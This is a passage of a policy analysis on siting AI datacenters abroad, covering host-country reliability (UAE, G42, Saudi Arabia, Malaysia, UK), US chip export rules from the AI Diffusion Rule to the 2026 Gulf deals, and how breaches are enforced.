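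These percentages don't measure control, which Richardson and colleagues say depends on a government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between the countries. The host country's police can enter the building. The operator's home government can fine the parent company or prosecute its executives, but it needs someone with physical or remote access to the site to carry out its orders. If the two governments give conflicting orders, local staff may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

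In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find a similar mismatch across the AI industry. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished models. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland have positions in nine of them, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have a position in one element, while four have activity in Vietnam. They conclude that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough to give a government control.

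### A 1-gigawatt campus in a hedging state

Suppose a hedging state, with close ties to both the United States and China, hosts a datacenter campus that draws 1 gigawatt. A state-backed local company owns the buildings and chips, and an American cloud company operates them. The chips are Nvidia B300s, the model that brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder.

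| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the chips | A datacenter draws about twice the rated power of its chips (Epoch AI) | 500 megawatts |
| Number of chips | Each B300 draws up to 1,400 watts (Nvidia's specifications) | about 360,000 |
| H100-equivalents | A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers (Nvidia's specifications) | about 900,000 |
| Share of world compute | The world had 27 to 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 (range estimated above) | 2% to 3% |

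The January figures provide a check on this result. The Decoder reported that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed just over 10 gigawatts, and Epoch bases its power figures on the chips alone. If a whole datacenter uses about twice as much power as its chips, 1 gigawatt would support about 750,000 H100-equivalents of average age. A campus full of newer, more efficient chips should have somewhat more, so 900,000 is plausible. The main uncertainty is whether "1 gigawatt" in an announcement refers to the whole datacenter or only the chips. If it refers only to the chips, the campus would have twice as many H100-equivalents.

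Two or three percent of the world's compute is within the single-digit range that Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could give a host real leverage. If China has 10% of the world total, this campus would equal between a fifth and a third of all the compute in China. The same number of chips would add only 3% to 5% to the American total. A transfer to China would therefore matter more as a gain for China than as a loss for the United States, provided China could use the chips.

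The campus's share of the world's stock would also shrink quickly without new deliveries. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would make up about 1% of it after one year and less than 1% after two. The host would need a steady supply of new chips to keep its share, and under current rules many of those would need American permission.

Epoch would list this campus under the host state in its location data and under the local company in its ownership data. Richardson and colleagues would count it as American-operated. If a Chinese company rented half the chips over the internet, none of these counts would show it.

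## Judging whether a host country can be relied on

Whether a 1-gigawatt campus in a country hedging between the United States and China is a reasonable risk depends largely on the host government. Officials and analysts have no agreed way of scoring hosts, but they repeatedly cite seven kinds of evidence.

| Criterion | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Security ties with Washington | Defense agreements, American bases, military cooperation with China | A government that needs American protection risks more in a dispute |
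| Investment in and from China | Stakes in Chinese technology companies, trade, Chinese owners | Business ties give Beijing something to bargain with |
| Chinese equipment and staff | Chinese hardware in datacenters and the networks around them | Hardware or employees can give an intruder a way in |
| Access laws | Powers to make an operator hand over data, especially in secret | The host may be able to get model weights legally |
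| Record on re-export | Past diversion and the quality of customs checks | Chips that arrive legally can still end up in China |
| Stability of the government | Succession, elections, how many people make the decisions | A new leader may drop an old promise |
| Cost of defecting | Chips, software and protection that Washington could withdraw | The host will compare this cost with whatever China offers |

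Averaging these criteria would be a mistake, because good defense ties don't protect model weights if the host's security service can order the operator to copy them.

### The United Arab Emirates between two militaries

The UAE is the hardest case and the one with the most evidence. Much of that evidence comes from CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a 2025 study based on a visit to the country. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange some of the meetings, so officials' assurances are partly what their government wanted Americans to hear, but the study still advised caution.

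American forces use Al Dhafra Air Base near Abu Dhabi, and in September 2024 the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. When BIS improved the UAE's export status in July 2026, it credited the country with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, that year's campaign against Iran (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

The UAE has worked with the Chinese military too. The two air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China, two months before the American designation. According to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, American agencies concluded around 2020 that Chinese military personnel were at a base in Abu Dhabi, after the Emiratis refused to let Americans into part of it. Its sources are two anonymous former officials, who did not explain how the agencies reached this conclusion.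 The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the UAE had stopped construction of a Chinese military port near Abu Dhabi at Washington's request, but leaked American documents indicated that work had resumed a year later. Such concerns helped stall a sale of F-35 fighter jets to the UAE.

### G42's break with China

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that builds datacenters and AI software. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. His private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company. G42 used equipment from Huawei and owned stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, which created TikTok.

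In January 2024, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with companies that supported the Chinese military. G42 denied connections to the Chinese government or its military industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

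A more specific allegation followed in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on American intelligence from 2022. The intelligence suggested that G42 had given Huawei flight software, which the Chinese military then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed but called on the US government to consider suspending further technology transfers to the UAE.

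G42 had begun to change suppliers before the committee's letter. In 2023, the CIA sent an officer to Abu Dhabi to assess whether the company could be trusted, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Emirati officials also learned through the officer what Washington wanted G42 to change. That December, Peng announced a break with Chinese hardware suppliers, telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

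G42 representatives later told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one admitted that much of it had already depreciated heavily. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited and seen Huawei equipment being removed. Microsoft had an interest in saying this, because it wanted American approval for its own business with G42.

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat (Microsoft, 2024). The companies' press release, *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi’s G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (PRNewswire, 2024), mentions an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on safety and security. The deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 also needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.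 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

The sale of G42's Chinese investments is less convincing. In February 2024, its investment arm, 42XFund, said that it had sold everything it owned in China. But in July, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm, had taken over the fund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Royal Group owned most of Lunate's parent company, so the holdings had moved between companies controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, the official who oversees the country's security. Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate* also describes him as controlling Lunate, which by then managed about $115 billion.

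Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised Washington, so the transfer of the ByteDance stake may not have broken any agreement. The transfer also matters less for security than the hardware does, since a small stake in ByteDance gives nobody access to a datacenter. But it suggests that Abu Dhabi's government wanted to satisfy the Americans without giving up its investments in China.

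An official who inspected only G42's buildings would miss that other Emirati organizations kept working with Chinese suppliers. The state-owned telecommunications company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered making its infrastructure, including datacenters, more energy-efficient. Eight months later it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* (2025) reports that an Emirati government services platform ran on the cloud of Tencent, another Chinese company.

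### Laws, re-exports and the ruling family

Written law is probably a poor guide to what the Emirati state can demand. If the state wanted data from a G42 datacenter, its national security adviser could ask for it, because he chairs G42. CSIS also cites reporting on DarkMatter, a state-controlled company involved in hacking journalists and activists. DarkMatter was dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. Operators should therefore plan for a host that may be able and willing to break into their systems.

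The UAE's record on re-exports is mixed. It is a major trading hub, which makes diversion easier, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies mentions its role in Iranian sanctions evasion. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the UAE a regional leader in trade controls and keeps an export control officer there. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) named two entities in the UAE, but it also named three in Turkey, a NATO ally, so counting such entries is a crude test of reliability.

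The Emirati government is stable in the sense that no election will replace it. Very few people make its decisions, so one of them, Sheikh Tahnoon, can carry out a promise across many companies at once or abandon it just as easily.

Emirati officials told CSIS that the United States was the unpredictable partner, because its rules kept changing between administrations and nobody would say what the UAE had to do to get a better classification. The complaint was fair, since the UAE was in the same restricted group as Yemen in late 2024 and in the same favored group as longstanding NATO allies by July 2026.

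### What Abu Dhabi would lose

The UAE's main reason to cooperate is that no other country can supply enough good chips. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that America's technological lead was the key reason they were willing to break with China in AI. A senior Microsoft executive said that the UAE would soon find it very hard to switch back, because so much of its software would depend on American systems.

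CSIS doubted this. G42 has the money and engineers to switch between systems, and it already works with several chip designers so that its customers don't have to care which chips they use. However, two of these designers, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also subject to US export controls, so buying from them reduces G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

The supply of AI specialists is another constraint. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of AI specialists in the UAE studied there, compared with more than half of those in Saudi Arabia. Many of the UAE's foreign-trained specialists could leave if a dispute with Washington put their work or safety at risk.

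### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Saudi Arabia also buys American chips while investing in Chinese AI. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, received at least some of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in December 2025. In 2024, the venture capital arm of the state oil company Aramco joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Aramco's investment is arguably more troubling than an old stake in ByteDance because it helped finance a company whose main business is competing with American AI developers.

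Lawfare also found that Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. But Transformer reported in late 2024 that Saudi Arabia was taking steps to limit its involvement with Chinese firms. One former official told Middle East Eye that the Saudis "might be a little better" than the Emiratis. The public evidence does not clearly favor either country.

Malaysia has no defense treaty with the United States, and China is its largest trading partner. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, and her office retracted the remarks a day later. That July, Malaysia started requiring permits to export American AI chips. These steps suggest its government takes American pressure seriously but would also like to buy from China.

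Malaysia has more political turnover than the Gulf states. Four prime ministers took office between 2018 and 2022, so an agreement with one government may not survive the next. But Malaysia's elections and courts suggest a lower risk of seizure.

Judging the government is only part of the problem in Malaysia. The Gulf's rulers control the companies that want the chips, but many datacenters in Malaysia belong to private companies that rent them to foreign customers. Some of those customers are Chinese, as in Megaspeed's case, and even a cooperative government may not know what the customers are doing.

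### Loyalty or a lack of alternatives

Some analysts think these countries will always hedge between the US and China and are therefore unsafe hosts. A senior Emirati strategist told CSIS that policymakers considered a complete break with China "anathema", which gives this view some support. If these analysts are right, a host will make concessions where Washington is watching, keep its Chinese options open elsewhere, and drift back to China once Chinese chips are good enough.

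Others expect a host country to stay loyal if it depends on American chips for its datacenters and American protection for its territory, because betraying the United States would put both at risk. Lawfare argues that Washington can use this dependence to ask for more, such as having Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services and restrict investment in Chinese AI. On this view, concessions should spread from one company to the rest of the economy.

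Events up to late 2026 support parts of both predictions. G42 gave up a large amount of Chinese hardware, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. Under the July rule, if G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their approved status. The UAE also supported the United States in the Iran war while Iranian missiles and drones were hitting its territory. That is strong evidence that the UAE is aligned with the United States against Iran, its own enemy, but much weaker evidence of how it would act in a dispute with China.

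Concessions do not seem to have spread far. Just Security found that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return for its better status in July. This may be because Washington did not demand any. The United States also gave up an easy way to demand them later when it let approved companies buy chips without a licence, although it could restore the licence requirement.

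The American upgrade of the UAE is weak evidence that the country is reliable. Before the first large chip approvals in 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that such ties may have helped the UAE's case. That possibility is reason enough for an official to check the UAE's grade independently, even if the ties were not decisive.

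A loyal host behaves much like a host with no alternative. China has not been able to offer the UAE comparable chips in large numbers, so the UAE has not had to turn down a good offer. Its loyalty would be tested if Huawei could supply a gigawatt campus on attractive terms. Huawei was already trying to sell to the UAE in 2024, when it cited slow American licensing as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

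### What signing Pax Silica proves

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. It began in December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE became its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as members in summer 2026. Bean considers it the best available forum of its kind, but notes that it had produced few tangible results and that critics called it unfocused and non-binding.

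On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further agreement under the initiative. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Malaysia did not sign. The declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and proposes five working groups (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026). It imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

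Both a committed partner and a hedging country would sign such a document, because it requires so little of them. If a working group asked members to remove Chinese equipment from the networks that serve AI datacenters, the UAE's agreement would be better evidence of its commitment.

### How much the word "ally" guarantees

The United Kingdom would do well on most of the seven criteria. It belongs to NATO and shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country. But like G42, it turned away from Huawei because of American pressure, after warnings about China had failed to persuade it. In January 2020, the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G mobile networks, despite American objections. It reversed the decision in July, after new US export controls had made Huawei's supply of chips uncertain, and gave operators until the end of 2027 to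 remove the equipment.

Britain also has strong access laws. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the government can secretly order a communications company to remove encryption that the company has applied. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had used this power to demand access to encrypted data that Apple's customers around the world had stored in its cloud. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The law has not been tested on the weights of an AI model, but an American operator in London could not rule out a secret order.

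Allies sometimes take control of foreign property as well. In April 2025, the UK Parliament passed an emergency law in one day that let ministers direct the operations of British Steel, a Chinese-owned company that was preparing to close the country's last blast furnaces. The government wanted to protect steel supply and jobs, and a future government might have similar concerns about a datacenter that its hospitals and banks depended on.

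Some treaty allies are much less dependable than Britain. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 after Turkey bought an air defense system from Russia. Ranking countries by alliance membership alone would put Turkey above Singapore, which is not a treaty ally.

An alliance like the one with Britain is most valuable against theft on China's behalf, because British intelligence would probably help to catch the thief. It offers less protection if the host government issues a lawful order or uses the datacenter as leverage. But Britain offers a better way to settle such disputes. Apple could challenge the British government's order before a tribunal, and the American government could press its case with a partner that wanted to preserve the relationship. A company in Abu Dhabi would have to rely more on its contract and on Washington's willingness to withhold the next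 shipment of chips.

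## Choosing the legal terms on which chips leave the country

After officials decide that a host country is reliable enough, they still have to settle how many chips it may have, who may own them and what happens if somebody breaks the terms. The United States tried three approaches between January 2025 and late 2026. It first wrote a worldwide formula, the AI Diffusion Rule, but dropped it before companies had to comply. It then negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. In July 2026, it gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a status under which the most important buyers there no longer need a licence.

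### A formula for the whole world

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, one aim was to keep most AI datacenters in the United States and allied countries. No other American regulation has followed the siting argument as closely.

The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, then divided the world into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a public database of AI policy, gives the details:

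- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips under a standing exception.
- The arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, and Macau, faced a presumption of denial.
- All other countries, from Poland and Israel to the UAE and Malaysia, could have a limited amount.

Only 10 of the 27 European Union members were in the top tier. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, was not, so it had the same limits as the UAE.

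Each country in the middle tier had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as much. Small buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Because the limits were in TPP, countries could have bought fewer chips as each new generation became more powerful. An allocation of 790 million TPP would have covered at most 20,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

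The national caps were looser than they looked, because they counted only chips that came in under individual licences. Large companies could instead become "validated end users", which BIS vets once and then allows to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule created two kinds:

- A national validated end user could come from any country outside D:5 and Macau, and needed a separate approval for each country where it operated. Its allocation in each country rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Two such companies in the UAE could together have had 640,000.
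- A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. One approval covered datacenters in most of the world, though Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) points out that the company had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new one.

Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its computing power. The table shows what they would mean for an American company with one million identical chips.

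| Location | Share of the company's computing power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 partners together | at least 75% | at least 750,000 |
| All other permitted countries together | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

A company that wanted as many chips abroad as possible could have put 500,000 in the United States, 250,000 in partner countries and 250,000 elsewhere. It would have had to spread the last group over at least four countries, such as 70,000 chips in each of three and 40,000 in a fourth. A Japanese company would have had the same 25% and 7% limits but would not have had to keep any chips in the United States.

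The 1-gigawatt campus in the earlier example would hold 360,000 B300s, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. That is nearly three times what a local company in a hedging state could have installed under the formula by 2027. An American company could have owned all the campus's chips only if it had more than five million B300s worldwide, but several American companies could have shared the site. The five that own 71% of the world's AI compute could together have put 1.3 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents in one country by mid-2026 if each had used its full 7% allowance there. The rule would have allowed a large American presence in the Gulf while preventing an Emirati company from building a comparable site.

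Validated end users also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, report Chinese ownership stakes, and run their datacenters to the security standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data. National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers. Both kinds needed permission to train the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are not public) outside the United States and the 18 partners. Without it, they could still run finished models elsewhere, and could fine-tune them (train them a little further) if this took no more than a quarter of the original computation.

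The rule therefore relied on distinguishing training from inference, which Aschenbrenner considered hard, and BIS would have depended on the company's own records to tell them apart.

### Repeal without a replacement

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, and the security standards in January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It also told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. President Trump was about to visit the Gulf, where governments wanted far more chips than the rule would have allowed their own companies.

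The complaint about complexity was reasonable, because a buyer in the middle tier had to work out whether it fell under the exception for small purchases or the national cap, or qualified as one of the two kinds of validated end user. But it could at least look up how much each route allowed.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule legally remained in place. The law firm Pillsbury observed that this left companies to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the announcement was itself a "rule", a finding that would have given Congress a formal chance to overturn it. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

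BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricts remote access by Chinese companies. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, highlights the benefit to American cloud companies. The document introduces licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying recipients with American headquarters if the seller reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company with universal status could have put up to 7% of its computing power in Malaysia. That ceiling is gone, so the company's nationality now matters more than the location of its datacenter.

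After the formula was dropped, older rules still required government approval for every sale of American chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as Just Security explains. But officials no longer had a published standard for how much to approve.

### Bargains with the Gulf states

The United States and the UAE announced an AI agreement during Trump's visit in May 2025. Reuters reported that a draft would allow the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies with datacenters in the UAE would get the rest.

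The two governments also announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It would hold 1.8 million chips by the earlier estimate of 360,000 B300s per gigawatt, or three to four years of deliveries at the reported rate. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance datacenters in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

During the same trip, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. Humain later spoke of receiving 600,000 chips over three years, a figure that Just Security traces to a company press release.

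In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, enough for a 100-megawatt datacenter in each country. The reported draft would have let G42 buy almost three times as many every year. According to Just Security, the department pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges before approving the sale, and attached security and reporting requirements. American companies also had licences. Microsoft said that month that it had permission to send the UAE chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s.

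Deliveries were even slower, and by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size. Satellite images suggested that Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, was still being built, though the war with Iran had almost certainly slowed construction. The figure of half a million chips a year was therefore a poor guide to how much compute the UAE had.

The next large deal was with Qatar. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated datacenters in Qatar. The deal includes rules on physical and remote access and requires sellers of computing power to check who their customers are. BIS is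 to monitor compliance.

Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, compares this allowance with the 35,000 chips that each of Qatar's neighbors got in 2025. The allowance is more than eight times as large, but it is a ceiling on two years of future licences, while the 2025 figures were for sales the department had already approved. The report also describes the 200,000 chips as going to datacenters that American companies own, but the department's announcement uses the word "operated". That wording would allow a Qatari company to own the chips and hire an American one to run them.

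The announcement does not name a chip model. If all 300,000 chips were B300s, they would need about 830 megawatts. The speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips has been doubling about every 17 months, so a chip delivered at the end of 2028 could be more than twice as fast as one delivered in late 2026. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power over time, whereas the Diffusion Rule's limits on total processing performance (TPP) would have stayed the same.

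### Chips without a licence in the UAE

The UAE had obtained better terms in July 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, a Reuters report, describes the change as a boost to relations with a country that was becoming more important to American strategy on Iran, and as a source of revenue for American technology companies. For AI chips, the UAE's move to Country Group A:5 matters less than a list of approved recipients in the same rule. According to the text in the Federal Register, the following can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

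- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The listed companies can receive any number of chips without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE still need one, including state-owned companies that are not on the list. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that finances many AI projects, is not on the list, but BIS intends to review licence applications involving it favorably.

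A company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Department of Defense does not appear in the text, although under the Diffusion Rule it took part in the annual review of national caps with the Departments of State and Energy. BIS published the July rule without seeking public comment because American law exempts such export rules from that step. The same exemption would allow a later administration to reverse the rule just as quickly.

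Both the final recipient of the chips and every end user must be on the list. This protects against resale to an unapproved Emirati company, but probably not against rental. US export law has not normally treated a customer who uses a chip over a network as an end user. Just Security warned that the July rule had removed limits on Chinese remote access in the UAE, because those limits were conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needed. But the July rule keeps general restrictions based on how a recipient uses the chips. The November rule on remote access is a restriction of this kind, so it should also apply to G42.

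BIS expected the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the kinds of product the rule affects. It is hard to estimate the number of chips involved from that figure, because a single application can be for tens of thousands of chips.

### Finding and punishing a breach

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Gulf licences and the Qatar deal | July 2026 rule for the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
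| Who decides | BIS, within published limits | The Commerce Department, after talks with the host government | The secretary of commerce, who consults two other officials |
| Main conditions | Public limits on location, security and training | Terms of each licence and agreement, mostly unpublished | Recipients and end users must be on the list; general bans on certain uses |
| How a breach would show | Inventories twice a year, yearly outside assessments, inspections | Company reports and BIS monitoring | Export records, checks by BIS staff in the UAE, intelligence |
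| Main penalty | Loss of validated status | No further licences | Removal from the list |

Suppose a datacenter company in Abu Dhabi secretly moves 5,000 chips to a firm that has no right to them. Under the Diffusion Rule, the company's next inventory would have been 5,000 chips short, unless the company lied. BIS could have inspected the site and checked the inventory against the servers, and an accredited outside assessor would have visited every year to certify security. The 2025 licences also require the company to send reports, but the public does not know how often or what the reports must contain.

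The same transfer would be illegal under the July rule, but the rule does not require recipients to submit regular inventories. The BIS export control officer in the UAE might find out through an inspection or a tip. BIS also relies on the local authorities to monitor trade, but in G42's case those authorities would have to report a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

Any breach of US export rules can also lead to fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and people who break the rules deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties are a serious threat to Microsoft or Amazon, whose executives and assets are mostly in the United States. They are less of a threat to foreign companies such as G42 or QAI, whose leaders can stay outside the United States and whose main risk is losing access to future chips.

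The effect of that threat depends on how many chips the company is still waiting for. A company with 35,000 chips and plans for several hundred thousand more has a lot to lose. One that already has most of the chips it wanted may manage without new deliveries for a year or two, until its chips fall too far behind. The Diffusion Rule's rising quarterly limits and the small licences of 2025 both kept buyers waiting for the next installment. The July rule lets approved companies order everything at once, although Nvidia's production and the pace of construction still limit how quickly the chips arrive.

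### What the United States gets in return

The main strategic argument for the deals is that they spread American technology and leave less of the market to Huawei. American companies are also set to run much of the new capacity, which extends American jurisdiction over it. These companies would get 80% of the chips under the reported UAE draft and two thirds under the Qatar deal.

The deals are also supposed to bring money into the United States. If the UAE really finances one gigawatt of American datacenters for each gigawatt it builds at home, the Abu Dhabi campus will not reduce the American share of the two countries' compute. Such financing is a good answer to the worry that Gulf sites will draw investment away from American ones, but it would not protect the chips in Abu Dhabi from theft or seizure.

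It is hard to tell how much of the investment would have happened without the agreement. MGX joined the American Stargate datacenter project in January 2025, four months before the agreement, so Emirati money was already going into American datacenters. The Commerce Department also had to press the UAE to deliver on its pledges. Some of the announced sums are implausible. The department says that the Qatar deal follows an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual GDP.

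Just Security suggests that officials probably wanted the July rule to reward a vocal supporter in the Iran war and to revive investments that slow licensing had delayed. The delays also hurt Washington by giving frustrated Emirati leaders more reason to consider other suppliers.

### Leverage and secrecy

Critics say the United States gave up its leverage too early. Just Security argues that control over compute may become one of Washington's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration handed it over to the UAE while asking for very little. G42 removed its Chinese hardware when it had few advanced American chips and needed permission for more, which gives the critics some support. Washington could have offered the July status in stages, for example in exchange for removing Chinese equipment from state-owned telecommunications networks or for regular chip inventories.

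The United States also loses leverage if a country makes the changes Washington asks for and still waits years for its chips, because other countries will then see little point in making similar changes. This argument would be a stronger defense of the July rule if the public knew what the UAE had agreed to do.

Just Security also expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. Qatar's deal four months later still had a cap and security conditions, so Washington has not made the Emirati terms standard for the region. But Qatar and Saudi Arabia can now cite those terms as a precedent in their next negotiations.

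The other main objection is that many of the terms are secret. The Commerce Department announced the number of chips for Qatar and the general subjects of the security requirements, but not the requirements themselves. Outsiders cannot tell whether QAI must let inspectors in without notice, or whether it would lose its allowance after a first violation. Some secrecy is sensible, since details of a datacenter's defenses would help an attacker. But the Diffusion Rule set out its security standards, reporting dates and grounds for revocation publicly without disclosing how any particular site was guarded.

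Secrecy is especially damaging when officials may have private interests. Just Security writes that secretive deals have linked chip sales to perceptions of corruption around Trump, whose family had business ties to G42's chairman. A published standard would not remove the conflict of interest, but it would let Congress and competing companies check whether the UAE got better terms than similar countries.

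None of the three approaches has given companies much certainty. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before BIS stopped defending it, and the Emirati status could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington, according to Just Security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. A company planning a datacenter that takes two years to build may need to convince more than one part of the government, and the answer could change before the datacenter is finished.

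Washington still has to decide what the UAE's G42 and Core42 must do to count as American companies by the April 2027 deadline, when their approvals expire automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The July rule does not define the requirement. If an American holding company is enough, Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control of G42 while it continues to buy chips without a licence. Requiring majority American ownership and independent management would give BIS much more influence over how G42 uses the chips.

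## What a government could gain by seizing a datacenter or threatening to

No government appears to have seized a foreign-owned AI datacenter so far. In August 2026, Brookings described the risks of building abroad and mentioned no such seizure. Police sometimes confiscate servers as evidence, but they don't run them for the benefit of the state. Estimates of what a host government would gain are therefore based on arithmetic, experience with large clusters, and seizures in other industries.

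### Dividing up the compute

Aschenbrenner's ratio of three to one, for a seizure of a quarter of the compute, is one case of a simple formula. If a host takes a share s, the other side keeps 1 − s, so the ratio between them is

(1 − s) / s

Seizing 25% gives a ratio of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1. At 5% the ratio is 19 to 1, and at 1% it is 99 to 1.

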